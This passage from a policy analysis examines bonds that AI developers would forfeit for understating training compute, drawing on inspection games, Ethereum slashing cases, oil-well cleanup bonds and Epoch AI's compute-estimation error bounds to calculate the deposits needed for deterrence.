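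A developer can forfeit no more than its bond, B. Once it has decided to risk that amount, it loses no more for hiding 90 percent of its compute than for hiding 60 percent, although the larger lie is easier to detect. Adding a fine can help, but only where detection is good. Suppose the regulator fines every liar it catches $300 million and never fines an honest developer. With a 50 percent detection rate, the necessary bond falls from $1.02 billion to about $710 million, but with a 5 percent rate it falls only from $12.5 billion to $12.1 billion.

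Shavell also compares liability for every accident with liability only for carelessness. People with limited assets take more care when they are liable only for carelessness, because proper care then frees them from liability instead of just making it less likely. Fines under the EU's AI Act follow a similar rule, since they require intent or negligence. A bond that depends only on a test result is closer to liability for every accident, but an appeal that reliably returned the money to honest developers would restore some of the stronger incentive.

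Developers might want to insure their bonds. Shavell's analysis suggests that this is harmless if the insurer can observe what the client does and set the premium accordingly. An insurer with access to the training records could charge more to a client it suspected of lying, or refuse to cover it. An insurer without such access would end up covering the bonds that clients forfeited by lying, and the bonds would deter much less.

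### Why the tester should commit in advance

Game theorists have studied the contest between inspectors and the parties they inspect since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats an inspection as an extension of a statistical test. The truth is fixed before an ordinary test begins, whereas an inspected party chooses whether to break the rules and can take the design of the test into account.

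Regulators do better if they announce their inspection strategy and bind themselves to it. Suppose a thorough investigation costs $10 million and the regulator decides case by case whether to carry one out. If it believes all developers are honest, it has no reason to spend the money. But once developers expect no investigation, lying becomes profitable. Without a commitment, some developers end up lying and the regulator investigates some of the time. A regulator that commits to investigating a fixed share of declarations, chosen at random, can make lying unprofitable from the start.

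The random choice matters when inspections are scarce. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the other side counts the visits and picks a moment to cheat. In the published version, von Stengel (2016) finds that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. A regulator that can carry out only three investigations a year should therefore avoid revealing when it has used the third.

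Qazi shows that the required bond grows in inverse proportion to the share of declarations tested. If the regulator tests only a quarter of declarations, the $1.02 billion bond becomes $4.08 billion. Honest developers' average loss to false alarms stays at $10 million, because they face fewer tests but forfeit a larger bond when a test wrongly flags them. The capital cost, however, rises from $82 million to $327 million a year. A test that uses cheap public data should therefore cover every declaration, while random selection makes more sense for expensive follow-up investigations.

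### When the same developer declares every year

Developers train new models regularly, so they would face the test many times. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that, when inspections continue indefinitely and both sides value the future less than the present, the inspector can judge a test by the average number of inspections before an alarm. The inspector calculates this average run length separately for legal and illegal behavior. With one test a year and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an honest developer waits an average of 100 years for its first false alarm. A persistent liar is caught after an average of two years if the detection rate is 50 percent, but after 20 years if it is 5 percent, by which time the managers who lied may have long since left.

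A deposit can become less effective at deterring repeated cheating if the holder takes only part of it each time. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study companies that deposit cryptocurrency and then answer customers' questions with an agreed AI model. A company can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Checkers rerun a random sample of the answers, and each time they catch the company, it loses a fixed share of its remaining deposit. Each penalty is therefore smaller than the last, while the saving from the cheaper model stays the same.

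The same could happen to an AI developer. Suppose it posts $2.04 billion, gains $500 million from each yearly lie and loses half the remaining deposit after each failed test. With a detection rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the first penalty of $1.02 billion is just large enough to deter a lie. After one failure, $1.02 billion remains and the next penalty is only $510 million. Another lie then adds about $250 million to the expected penalty but brings in $500 million, so the developer has reason to keep lying.

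Shang and colleagues calculate how much larger the deposit has to be to prevent this. Let c be the chance of catching a lie in each round, s the share of the deposit taken, and d the value of the next round relative to the current one. The deposit that would deter a single lie has to grow by a factor of at least:

1 + d × c × s ÷ (1 − d)

In one of their examples, with c = 1 percent, s = 20 percent and d = 0.95, the factor is only 1.04. For a yearly compute declaration with c = 50 percent, s = 50 percent and d = 0.9, it would be 3.25. The problem is worse for a test that works well, because frequent penalties use up the deposit faster.

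Shang and colleagues also conclude that three existing services allow profitable cheating, worth 1.5 to 8 percent of honest income. This is hard to reconcile with their reported parameter ranges, in which even the smallest deposit, audit rate and slashing share give an expected penalty of 0.5 times the payment per query. The largest gain from cheating is 0.4 times that payment, or 0.41 after their correction for repeated play. The mechanism they describe is real, but these services seem to hold large enough deposits to avoid it.

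Two simple remedies are to make the developer restore the full deposit before its next declaration, as Qazi's model assumes, or to let the holder take the whole deposit at the first failure. Qazi favors taking everything because the penalty then requires the smallest deposit and the lowest capital cost. Shang and colleagues point out that one false alarm would then wipe out an honest company's stake and force it out of the market. In their simulations, taking everything made every form of cheating unprofitable, but they still prefer partial penalties because computers sometimes produce slightly different answers even when the company is honest.

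For a compute bond, the amount lost matters more than the share. Losing all of a $1.02 billion deposit costs an honest developer as much as losing half of a $2.04 billion one. A partial penalty protects honest developers only if it is smaller in dollars, and then it deters less. A rule that took all of a smaller bond but let the developer post a new one and continue would avoid both the shrinking deposit and the expulsion of honest companies.

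Repetition also has an advantage, since a developer that fails a test may lose future business as well as its bond. In Qazi's model, a provider that fails an audit moves to a lower rank and earns less until it passes again. The deposit plus the discounted value of that lost income must reach the deterrence ratio. Suppose losing its good standing would cost an AI developer $10 billion. At a detection rate of 5 percent, it would need a bond of $2.5 billion instead of $12.5 billion. Its capital cost would fall from $1 billion a year to $200 million, because its good standing ties up no capital. Its average loss to false alarms would still be $125 million, since a false alarm would damage its reputation too.

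Qazi judges that where networks audit computing by sampling its results, they must rely mainly on reputation, because a deposit large enough to deter cheating on its own will often be infeasible. As a cheaper substitute becomes harder to tell apart from the promised work, the detection gap approaches zero and the necessary deposit grows without limit. Qazi infers this from a theoretical model and offers no measurements. Shang and colleagues tested detection by comparing AI models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with substitutes that were cheaper to run. Their signals revealed the switch in all nine pairs, more clearly when the substitute was much cheaper. However, their prompts came from templates, and nobody was adapting the substitute to escape detection. Outside estimates of training compute face the same difficulty as Qazi's sampled audits, because a slightly false declaration is hard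 to distinguish from an honest one.

### Voluntary bonds

No law requires AI developers to post bonds on their compute declarations, so the first bonds might be voluntary. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which voluntary commitments work. Two developers compete for a large prize. Each can follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and advance 1.5 times as fast. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose all its winnings.

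In this model, regulation is useful only when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers choose safety on their own. Below it, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, so punishing everyone who skips precautions makes them worse off. Han and colleagues therefore let developers decide whether to sign a safety commitment. A sanction slows signatories that break the commitment, and non-signatories face no penalty. They simulated 100 developers that copy each other's successful strategies. In the middle range, this arrangement produced more safety than punishment alone when punishment was relatively inefficient. It did not suppress risk-taking in the low range.

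The commitment works because signatories behave safely only toward other signatories. A developer that refuses to sign faces a rival that also skips precautions, so refusing brings less advantage. A voluntary bond would need a similar incentive, such as better terms from customers, investors or cloud companies. Without one, developers with something to hide would not post a bond.

The model assumes that everyone can see who broke a promise, so it has no false alarms or missed violations. Its penalty is slower development rather than the loss of money a bond would impose. It also counts a disaster as a loss only to the developer that took the risk. If accidents harm the public, the range in which risk-taking is desirable shrinks and the case for a compulsory bond is stronger. Even in the model, some developers sign and then cheat when sanctions are weak.

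### Prizes larger than any deposit

The $500 million gain in the example represents ordinary commercial advantages, such as avoiding the cost and delay of extra safety work. Some developers may expect far more from a secret training run. If a developer thinks a hidden lead is worth $100 billion, the bond would have to be $204 billion, even with a 50 percent detection rate.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a much larger version of a compute bond, in which the United States would place money or other assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. They warn that an amount that is politically feasible today might be trivial for a country that already has powerful AI, because AI could bring military dominance and enormous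 economic growth. They still consider such deposits among the more promising ways for a state to make its promises costly to break, though they describe escrow as speculative and far outside current policy.

The objection applies fully to a developer that expects to outgrow its regulator, but it is weaker for companies that want to avoid a reporting duty, because they have less to gain. A bond could therefore still deter ordinary evasions, but a government would need other means against the most ambitious ones.

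Patell and Guest suggest one way to make large deposits cheaper. A country could place AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and keep using them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the country broke its promise. An AI developer could pledge chips in the same way. This would avoid most of the capital cost of a deposit, because the developer could keep using the chips. But chips lose value as newer ones appear, so the developer would have to add more over time.

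### Who holds the money and who decides

The deposit has to stay in place long enough for evidence to appear. Patell and Guest warn that if the return date is fixed, the depositor can wait for it and then break its promise. A compute declaration concerns the past, so the risk is instead that the developer recovers its money before a leak or a later publication reveals the lie. Shang and colleagues propose releasing deposits gradually after a withdrawal request while the remainder stays at risk. If the holder kept $1.02 billion for one year and released it evenly over the next two, the total cost to the developer would be about $163 million at 8 percent a year. The cost would be lower if the holder passed on the interest the deposit earned.

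The holder should be out of reach of both sides. Patell and Guest consider whether a powerful state might take its assets back by force. A company is more likely to ask its government to pressure the holder, which is a reason to keep the money in another country or with an international institution. Neither the tester nor the regulator should keep forfeited bonds, since they would then profit from false alarms. The money could go to the public treasury, or partly to informants.

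In the cryptocurrency systems that Qazi describes, a program holds the deposit and takes it automatically when the depositor fails an audit. Nobody has to decide whether to carry out the punishment, so the threat is fully credible. A program is poorly suited to compute declarations, though, because an honest developer may have a good explanation for a failed test, such as computation that European rules let it exclude, and somebody has to assess that explanation.

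The person who decides whether a bond is forfeited may hesitate to take a very large one. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. A regulator with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be similarly reluctant to take a $12.5 billion bond, and each case it dropped would lower the effective detection rate. It helps to publish the rule in advance and to give the decision to a panel that has no part in setting policy toward the industry.

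An appeal can improve the scheme if it brings in new evidence. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and an honest developer can show a reviewer confidential records that outsiders never see. Suppose a public-data test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate flags 53 percent of developers that declare half their compute. Suppose the review then clears 80 percent of the honest developers that were flagged and, by mistake, 10 percent of the dishonest ones. The final false-alarm rate is 1 percent and the detection rate is about 48 percent. The bond must then be $1.07 billion, compared with $1.92 billion for a public-data test that reaches a 1 percent false-alarm rate without an appeal.

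The appeal also protects honest developers much more than liars. In the earlier example of 100 developers, 10 of whom declare only half their compute, it cuts the average number of deposits that honest developers lose from 4.5 to 0.9, and the number that liars lose from 5.3 to 4.8. These gains depend on records that are hard to forge. A liar can rewrite its own logs, so the reviewer should also ask for documents from others, such as the utility's electricity bills, the chip maker's invoices and the cloud company's usage records.

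## Bonds in use: when deposits are forfeited in practice

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, has penalized more than 500 deposits since December 2020, mostly for technical mistakes rather than attempts to cheat. The penalty is automatic because two signed messages that contradict each other are conclusive evidence. Penalties on other bonds depend on repeating a computation or on an inspector's judgment. For decades, US deposits for cleaning up oil and gas wells were so small that an operator could save money by abandoning a well and losing the deposit.

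### Two signatures that contradict each other

Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022. A validator is a program with its own secret signing key and a deposit of at least 32 ETH, the network's currency. One company can run thousands of them. About every six and a half minutes, each validator signs an attestation, a vote on which blocks belong in the chain. Every few months, it also proposes a block.

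An Ethereum validator loses part of its deposit if it signs two contradictory messages, such as two different blocks for the same 12-second slot or two incompatible attestations. Only someone with the validator's secret key can produce its signatures, so the two messages prove the offense to anyone who sees them. According to the *Slashing* chapter of eth2book, Ben Edgington's online guide to Ethereum, the penalty takes effect once a validator includes this evidence in a block, and that validator earns a reward for including it. A validator that merely fails to vote loses about as much as the vote would have earned.

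*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) reports 248 slashings from December 2020 to May 15, 2023, 230 for attestations and 18 for block proposals. That is about one for every 2,300 validators active on the last day. In 81 percent of cases, the penalty came within ten slots, or two minutes, of the offense, whereas the evidence needed to forfeit a compute bond might take years to emerge.

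The total has since more than doubled. Rated's *Slashings*, a live counter that includes events up to March 2026, lists 573 slashed validators. The slashings occurred in only 151 incidents, the largest involving 77 validators. The slashed ETH amounts to about 0.001 percent of all deposits.

These numbers may be low because few validators were tempted to cheat, so they don't show that the bonds deter cheating. A single validator gains almost nothing by contradicting itself, because an attack on the chain needs many others to join. But a developer just above a legal threshold can gain from a false declaration without help.

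### Mostly mistakes

Most slashed validators seem to have had honest owners. According to eth2book, all but one of the cases appear to have come from operators running the same keys on two machines at once. Operators may do this to keep a backup running, since a validator earns nothing while offline. If both machines are active, they can sign different messages for the same slot.

Professional operators make this mistake too. Rated attributes 108 of the slashed validators to the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, 99 to Bitcoin Suisse, 50 to Ankr and 20 to Launchnodes. These four companies account for nearly half the total. Another 227 belong to individuals who run their own validators.

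Most of Ankr's losses came on September 10, 2025, when the network slashed 39 Ankr validators. The validators ran on SSV software, which divides each validator's work among several operators. According to SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025), the company's monitoring detected the slashing at 13:17, its staff contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr shut down the affected operators seven minutes later. By 15:44 Ankr had confirmed that its staff caused the slashing by starting a second copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance.

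SSV Labs has an interest in clearing its own software, but Ankr's admission supports SSV's account. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), an incident page from a community of validator owners, also attributes the event to operator error. A separate slashing of one validator that morning remained unexplained. SSV's logs contained only one of the two contradictory signatures, and its staff could not say where the other came from.

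Conclusive evidence therefore shows what a depositor did but not why. A compute bond would have the same problem even if the test were perfect. A developer might leave out a fine-tuning run because two departments kept separate records, and its declaration would be as false as if it had lied.

Ethereum deals with this by keeping the penalties for isolated offenses small. The initial penalty used to be 1/32 of the deposit, or 1 ETH, but the specification now sets it at 1/4,096, or about 0.008 ETH. The validator also has to leave the network and pays small penalties for missed votes over the next 36 days. An isolated offense costs less than 0.1 ETH in total, from a 32 ETH deposit.

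The penalty rises steeply when many validators offend at about the same time:

additional penalty = B × 3S ÷ T, but never more than B

Here B is the validator's deposit, S is the total deposits of all validators slashed within 18 days of it, and T is the total deposits on the network. If validators holding 1 percent of all deposits are slashed together, each loses another 3 percent of its deposit. If validators holding a third are slashed together, they lose their entire deposits. Ethereum's designers chose this formula because a real attack needs many validators, while a maintenance error usually affects few.

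This formula would be a poor fit for compute bonds. If ten developers fail a test based on public data in the same month, they may all have lied, or the tester may have made one mistake that affects all ten estimates, such as overrating the speed of a common chip. Simultaneous failures would be a reason to check the test before taking anyone's money.

### A thief who could afford the penalty

The exception in eth2book's list was deliberate. In April 2023 a validator took money from automated trading programs by exploiting a flaw in widely used software that passes blocks between the companies that assemble them and the validators that propose them. Unchained (2023) put the amount at $25 million, while *Post mortem* (2023), by Flashbots, which maintained the software, put it at about $20 million.

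The network slashed the validator, but the initial penalty took only 1/32 of its deposit, which was worth about $58,000 at the market price of roughly $1,800 per ETH. Even if detection had been certain and the validator had lost the full deposit, it would have kept more than 99 percent of the gain. Ethereum's designers had sized the deposit to protect the chain against large coalitions, so this case is a poor test of that protection. It does show that excellent evidence can't compensate for a bond that is far too small.

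Prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud over the episode, but the jury could not reach a verdict. A judge acquitted them in November 2026 because prosecutors had not shown that the brothers made any material misrepresentation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Losing part of the deposit may therefore have been the only penalty for the exploit.

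### Offenses that a program cannot prove

Ethereum's automatic penalty is an example of algorithmic slashing, in which a program checks the evidence and takes the money. Social slashing leaves the decision to people. a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, published in January 2023, explains why some offenses need social slashing. Validators can harm users by refusing to include their transactions, but no signature proves a refusal, and a missing transaction may have arrived late or been lost on the way.

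The community can still punish such validators through social slashing, which means agreeing to run a new version of the blockchain in which the accused have lost their deposits. The penalty works only if most users adopt that version. According to Helius, a company that provides services for the Solana blockchain, Solana has relied on this manual approach throughout its history. The community can consider any kind of evidence, including a good excuse, but the process is slow and depends on people's willingness to act.

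Under-declaring compute is more like refusing a transaction than double-signing, because hidden operations leave no signed record that contradicts the declaration. Someone therefore has to weigh indirect evidence.

### Agreeing to cheat before any bond is at risk

Algorithmic slashing has a further weakness, because validators themselves have to put the penalty into a block. The usual argument for slashing is that an attacker needs accomplices and can find them only by signing conflicting blocks and waiting for others to follow, so it risks its deposit before it knows whether the attack will succeed.

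*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes a way around this risk. Validators first register their interest in an attack with a public program on the blockchain. Registering involves no conflicting signatures, so they cannot be slashed for it. At a deadline, the program adds up the registered validators' voting power. If the total is too low, the plan ends and nobody loses anything. If it is high enough to approve two conflicting blocks and keep unwanted transactions out, the validators carry out the attack, block every attempt to slash them, and withdraw their deposits.

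Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that in their model no validator willing to attack can do better by departing from this plan, even if the gain is tiny compared with the deposit. A larger deposit doesn't help, because the attackers never lose it. Rewards for informers don't help either, provided each member posts a second deposit with the group and forfeits it if any member is slashed. If the network tried to punish registration itself, members could register through anonymous accounts.

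The result depends on strong assumptions. The coalition must be larger than an ordinary attack on the chain would require, and everything has to happen on schedule. The model also leaves out any fall in the currency's value after a successful attack, which could cost the attackers more than they gained. Chung and Liu-Zhang say they did not aim to design a usable attack, and they accept that slashing can still discourage carelessness.

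A compute bond would avoid the central weakness if an independent party held the deposit, much as Chung and Liu-Zhang note that social slashing brings in an outside enforcer. But if the bond punishes only false declarations, a developer and its cloud provider could still agree on matching false records before either signs a declaration, without risking the deposit.

### Markets for computing power

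Some bonds already cover AI computations, but mostly those for answering questions rather than training models. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service whose provider forfeits a deposit if somebody repeats the computation and gets a different answer. This guards against the secret use of cheaper models, the kind of cheating that Shang and colleagues studied.

The procedure has five steps:

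1. The customer's request fixes everything that could affect the answer, including the model, the type of chip, the software version and the starting value for random choices.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, together with a signed receipt.
3. For a fixed period, anyone may challenge the result.
4. After a challenge, a committee of other depositors repeats the computation inside protected hardware that keeps the customer's data private.
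5. Each member votes on whether the new answer matches the old one byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds find a match, the provider is slashed and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

The challenger and the committee receive part of the forfeited money. Anyone can also request a cheaper check by a few randomly chosen depositors, but that check cannot lead to a penalty.

The comparison works only if honest operators' computers produce identical answers, which they normally don't. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding changes the last digits. EigenAI uses software that fixes the order and runs at 95 to 98 percent of normal speed. In the developers' tests, two machines with Nvidia H100 chips answered 1,000 prompts, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. When they compared an H100 with the older A100, no outputs matched. The committee therefore needs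 the same type of chip as the provider.

Honest providers still risk losing their deposits. During testing, faulty memory changed some results until the developers turned on error correction, and a provider with the same fault could have lost its deposit. Slightly more than a third of the committee could also slash an honest provider's deposit by voting falsely, because a result needs two-thirds of the votes to stand. Alves and colleagues assume that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of the verifiers' deposits, which leaves no margin if the committee is even slightly less honest than the verifiers as a whole.

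The tests show that honest providers can pass, but they don't show how often anyone would challenge a result. This gap matters because a provider that lies loses nothing if no one challenges it. Extending the scheme to training would require repeating steps of the training run, with access to the developer's data and enough matching chips.

Providers can also lie about their equipment. The best-known case involves io.net, a network that rents out graphics chips belonging to many different suppliers. In spring 2024 the company found that people had registered nonexistent chips to collect rewards, and began requiring machines to solve test problems. Nobody forfeited a bond, because io.net had not yet launched the currency in which suppliers now post deposits. Most of what is known comes from the company, so the episode doesn't show how common such false claims are. It is still a clear example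 of over-declaration, and a simple test can expose this kind of lie because a chip that doesn't exist can't do the work.

### Cleanup bonds for oil and gas wells

Companies that drill for oil and gas on US federal land have posted bonds for decades. When a well stops producing, the company must plug it and restore the land. If it doesn't, the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees the wells, can take the bond and use it to pay for the work.

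The bonds that operators post for oil and gas wells on federal land have been far too small to cover cleanup. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2019 that they averaged $2,122 per well in 2018. Cleaning up a well typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000, so the average bond covered about a tenth of the cost at the low end and less than 2 percent at the high end. An operator with no other assets to protect could save almost $18,000 by abandoning a well with even the cheapest typical cleanup. The Bureau of Land Management identified 89 newly abandoned wells between July 2017 and April 2019.

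Part of the reason was that the minimum amounts had not changed for decades. A company could cover all its wells on one lease with $10,000, an amount set in 1960, or all its wells in one state with $25,000, set in 1951. These blanket bonds did not grow with the number of wells, so a company with 100 wells in a state could post as little as $250 for each.

In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state, and it abolished a $150,000 bond that had covered a company's wells nationwide. Most of the increase only made up for inflation, since $10,000 in 1960 was worth about $106,000 in 2024 dollars. The company with 100 wells would now post at least $5,000 per well, still a quarter of the cost of a cheap cleanup.

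Compute bonds could become less effective much faster. The value of a false declaration may change with each generation of models, so a fixed dollar amount could be out of date within a few years. A single bond for all of a developer's models would also have the same problem as the blanket bonds, because the deposit would stay the same while the number of possible false declarations grew.

Deciding when to take a cleanup bond requires judgment, even though an unplugged well is easy to see. An idle well might be abandoned, or its owner might be waiting for a higher oil price. Inspectors have to decide how long to wait, and a company in financial trouble has an incentive to ask for more time.

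### How strong the evidence has to be

The cases differ most in what triggers the loss of a deposit:

| Trigger | Example | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive proof | Two contradictory signatures on Ethereum | The proof does not distinguish fraud from carelessness |
| Repeated computation | A different answer when EigenAI's committee reruns a request | Faulty hardware or dishonest committee members |
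| Inspector's judgment | An oil or gas well that its owner fails to clean up | Idle wells can be hard to tell from abandoned ones |

A compute bond based on public estimates would rest on weaker evidence than conflicting signatures or a repeated computation. It would depend on judgment, as cleanup bonds do, but an inspector can visit a well. Someone estimating compute from satellite pictures has to infer what happened inside a building from its size and cooling equipment. Automatic forfeiture would be hard to justify on such evidence alone.

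A developer could forfeit its bond immediately if it signed two contradictory declarations, while every other suspicion went to a review panel. For example, it might report 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a regulator, to stay below the European threshold, and 4 × 10^25 for the same model to investors, to impress them. If it had signed both statements and both used the same counting rule, the contradiction would prove that at least one was false, much as two conflicting signatures prove a validator's misconduct on Ethereum. This rule would catch only careless liars, but enforcing it would not require an estimate of the true figure.

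## Estimating one training run from public information

Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to reliably detect modest underreporting. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a public database of AI models, treats even its best estimates as uncertain by a factor of three. If a test based on such estimates flagged 1 percent of honest developers, it would catch only about one in ten developers that used twice the compute they declared.

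### Three ways to fill in a missing figure

When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database. Otherwise Epoch AI estimates the figure using one of three methods, which its *Estimation* explains with worked examples.

The hardware method multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by utilization. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. The estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Only the chip-days come from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilization and 16-bit arithmetic, which the V100 performs much faster than 32-bit arithmetic. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week on one V100 but not the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. Those missing details could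 change the estimate by a factor of four.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and data when it can, because it then doesn't have to guess utilization. For the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, it adds up the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 per token for the forward pass. Tripling this to include the backward pass and multiplying by 7.5 billion tokens gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut 6 × P × D, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives about 37 percent more, because it counts the parameters in tables that convert words into numbers by lookup rather than arithmetic. These tables make up a much smaller share of a large model, so the shortcut is more accurate there.

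If developers reveal too little for either method, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores (its results on standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models for which both are known, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. It then combines the estimates from many benchmarks with any information about the developer's chips. Better training methods would distort the result, so for leading models of 2024 it fitted the curves only to models roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so.

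Each database entry carries a label that stands for a 90 percent confidence interval:

- Confident means within a factor of 3 in either direction. It covers figures that developers report themselves, and hardware estimates in which only the utilization is a guess.
- Likely means within a factor of 10, for cases with further gaps, such as MedBERT's number format.
- Speculative means within a factor of 31, for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is an example, because it depends on secondhand reports of the chips and the training time.

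Epoch AI's staff assign these labels by judging how uncertain the inputs are, not by checking past estimates against true figures that came out later. The Confident label is also less useful for a bond than it looks, since a figure the developer reported can't independently test the developer's declaration. A developer with something to hide would publish few details, leaving the tester with a Likely or Speculative estimate.

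The estimate and the declaration also have to cover the same work. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from the main training compute, whereas the European rules add the two together and include the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Comparing the two figures directly would make some under-declarations look smaller than they were.

### From error bounds to detection rates

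Epoch AI has not turned its bounds into a test of declarations, but the calculation is short. It requires two assumptions: that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on the truth, and that the tester accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate. For a Confident estimate, the steps are:

1. In a bell curve, 90 percent of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.099, so one standard deviation is 1.099 ÷ 1.645 = 0.668.
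2. Only 1 percent of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the center. Since 2.326 × 0.668 = 1.554 and e^1.554 = 4.7, the tester flags a declaration when the estimate is more than 4.7 times as large.
3. If the developer used twice what it declared, the whole curve moves up by the logarithm of 2, which is 0.693, or 1.04 standard deviations. The estimate still has to be 1.29 standard deviations too high to trigger the test, which happens 9.9 percent of the time.
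4. The detection gap is 0.099 − 0.01 = 0.089, so the bond must be about 11 times the gain from lying.

The same steps give the other rows of the table. The first row shows what would happen if someone could estimate training compute to within 30 percent.

| Quality of estimate | 90% bound (factor) | Flag when estimate ÷ declaration exceeds | Caught if true compute is 2× declared | Caught if true compute is 10× declared | Bond needed to deter the 2× lie |
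|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent error | 1.3 | 1.45 | 98% | almost 100% | 1.03 × gain |
| Confident | 3 | 4.7 | 9.9% | 87% | 11 × gain |
| Likely | 10 | 26 | 3.4% | 25% | 42 × gain |
| Speculative | 31 | 129 | 2.3% | 11% | 77 × gain |

If a false declaration is worth $500 million, the bond would have to be $5.6 billion with a Confident estimate, $21 billion with a Likely one and $38 billion with a Speculative one. Even very large understatements would often go undetected. A company that trained with 10^26 FLOP and declared just under the European threshold of 10^25 would escape a test based on a Likely estimate three times out of four. With a Speculative estimate, the tester could flag that company only if the estimate came out at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP or higher.

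A looser test would again cost honest developers less. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a Confident estimate would catch 27 percent of the developers that declared half their compute, and the bond would fall from $5.6 billion to about $2.3 billion. Deterring a lie worth $500 million would still cost an honest developer almost $300 million a year in false alarms and capital cost.

These figures are sensitive to the assumption about errors. A 1 percent false-alarm rate depends on how often rare, large errors occur, and a 90 percent interval gives little information about that. If Epoch AI's staff were somewhat overconfident, and only 80 percent of their Confident estimates fell within a factor of three of the true value, the test in the table would flag 3.5 percent of honest developers instead of 1 percent.

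The scheme would be practical with an error of 30 percent, because the bond would barely need to exceed the gain. No method using only public information is nearly that precise when a model's developer publishes nothing. But Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that robust audits of companies' own compute logs could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if the companies tried to cheat.

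### Why more models help less than more blocks

An AI developer might release five models a year, and the errors in the five compute estimates are related, because the tester probably made the same guesses for all of them. A miner's waiting times, by contrast, are independent.

A wrong assumption about utilization can push the estimates for many models in the same direction. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) converts the compute of Chinese models into dollars and simulates the uncertainty 50,000 times. Each simulation applies a single utilization figure to every model, because Denain and Wu consider utilization mostly a feature of the market and the period rather than of a single model. They assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training, below the usual 30 to 50 percent, because the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China,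 has slower memory and connections. If the tester uses 35 percent and the true figure is 15 percent, every estimate is too high by a factor of 2.3.

Suppose a developer declares half the true compute for each of five models, and the tester averages five Confident estimates on a logarithmic scale. If the errors in those estimates were independent, the test would catch the developer 50 percent of the time. If half of the error variance came from mistakes that affect all five models, the detection rate would be 16 percent. Even with an unlimited number of models, it would rise only to about 20 percent, because averaging can't remove a shared mistake. A developer that lies about only one of its five models would be even harder to catch this way.

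Mistakes shared by the estimates for two models cancel out when the tester compares the models. If a developer declares the same compute for two models trained on the same kind of chip, but one used four times as many chip-hours, a wrong guess about typical utilization cannot explain the difference. One reliable disclosure can also correct the estimates for a developer's other models.

Utilization may become harder to guess as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The model must generate many answers, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give utilization for this stage as 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. A tester who assumed 40 percent utilization for chips that ran at 5 percent would overestimate the computation they did by a factor of eight.

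### DeepSeek-V3: two counts that agree

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough about one of its models for outsiders to compare both ways of counting. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

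The count from the model is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 2.664 million hours at full speed would produce 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utilization of 35 percent. Dividing by the peak output of all 2.788 million hours gives 33 percent, but this slightly understates utilization because the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only the main stage. Both results are within the typical range.

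The comparison would expose some mistakes, such as using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation. That would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold, but would require the chips to have run at more than six times their peak speed. The count from the model is probably a little low, because it leaves out small extra modules, which users can discard, that DeepSeek trained to predict more than one token ahead.

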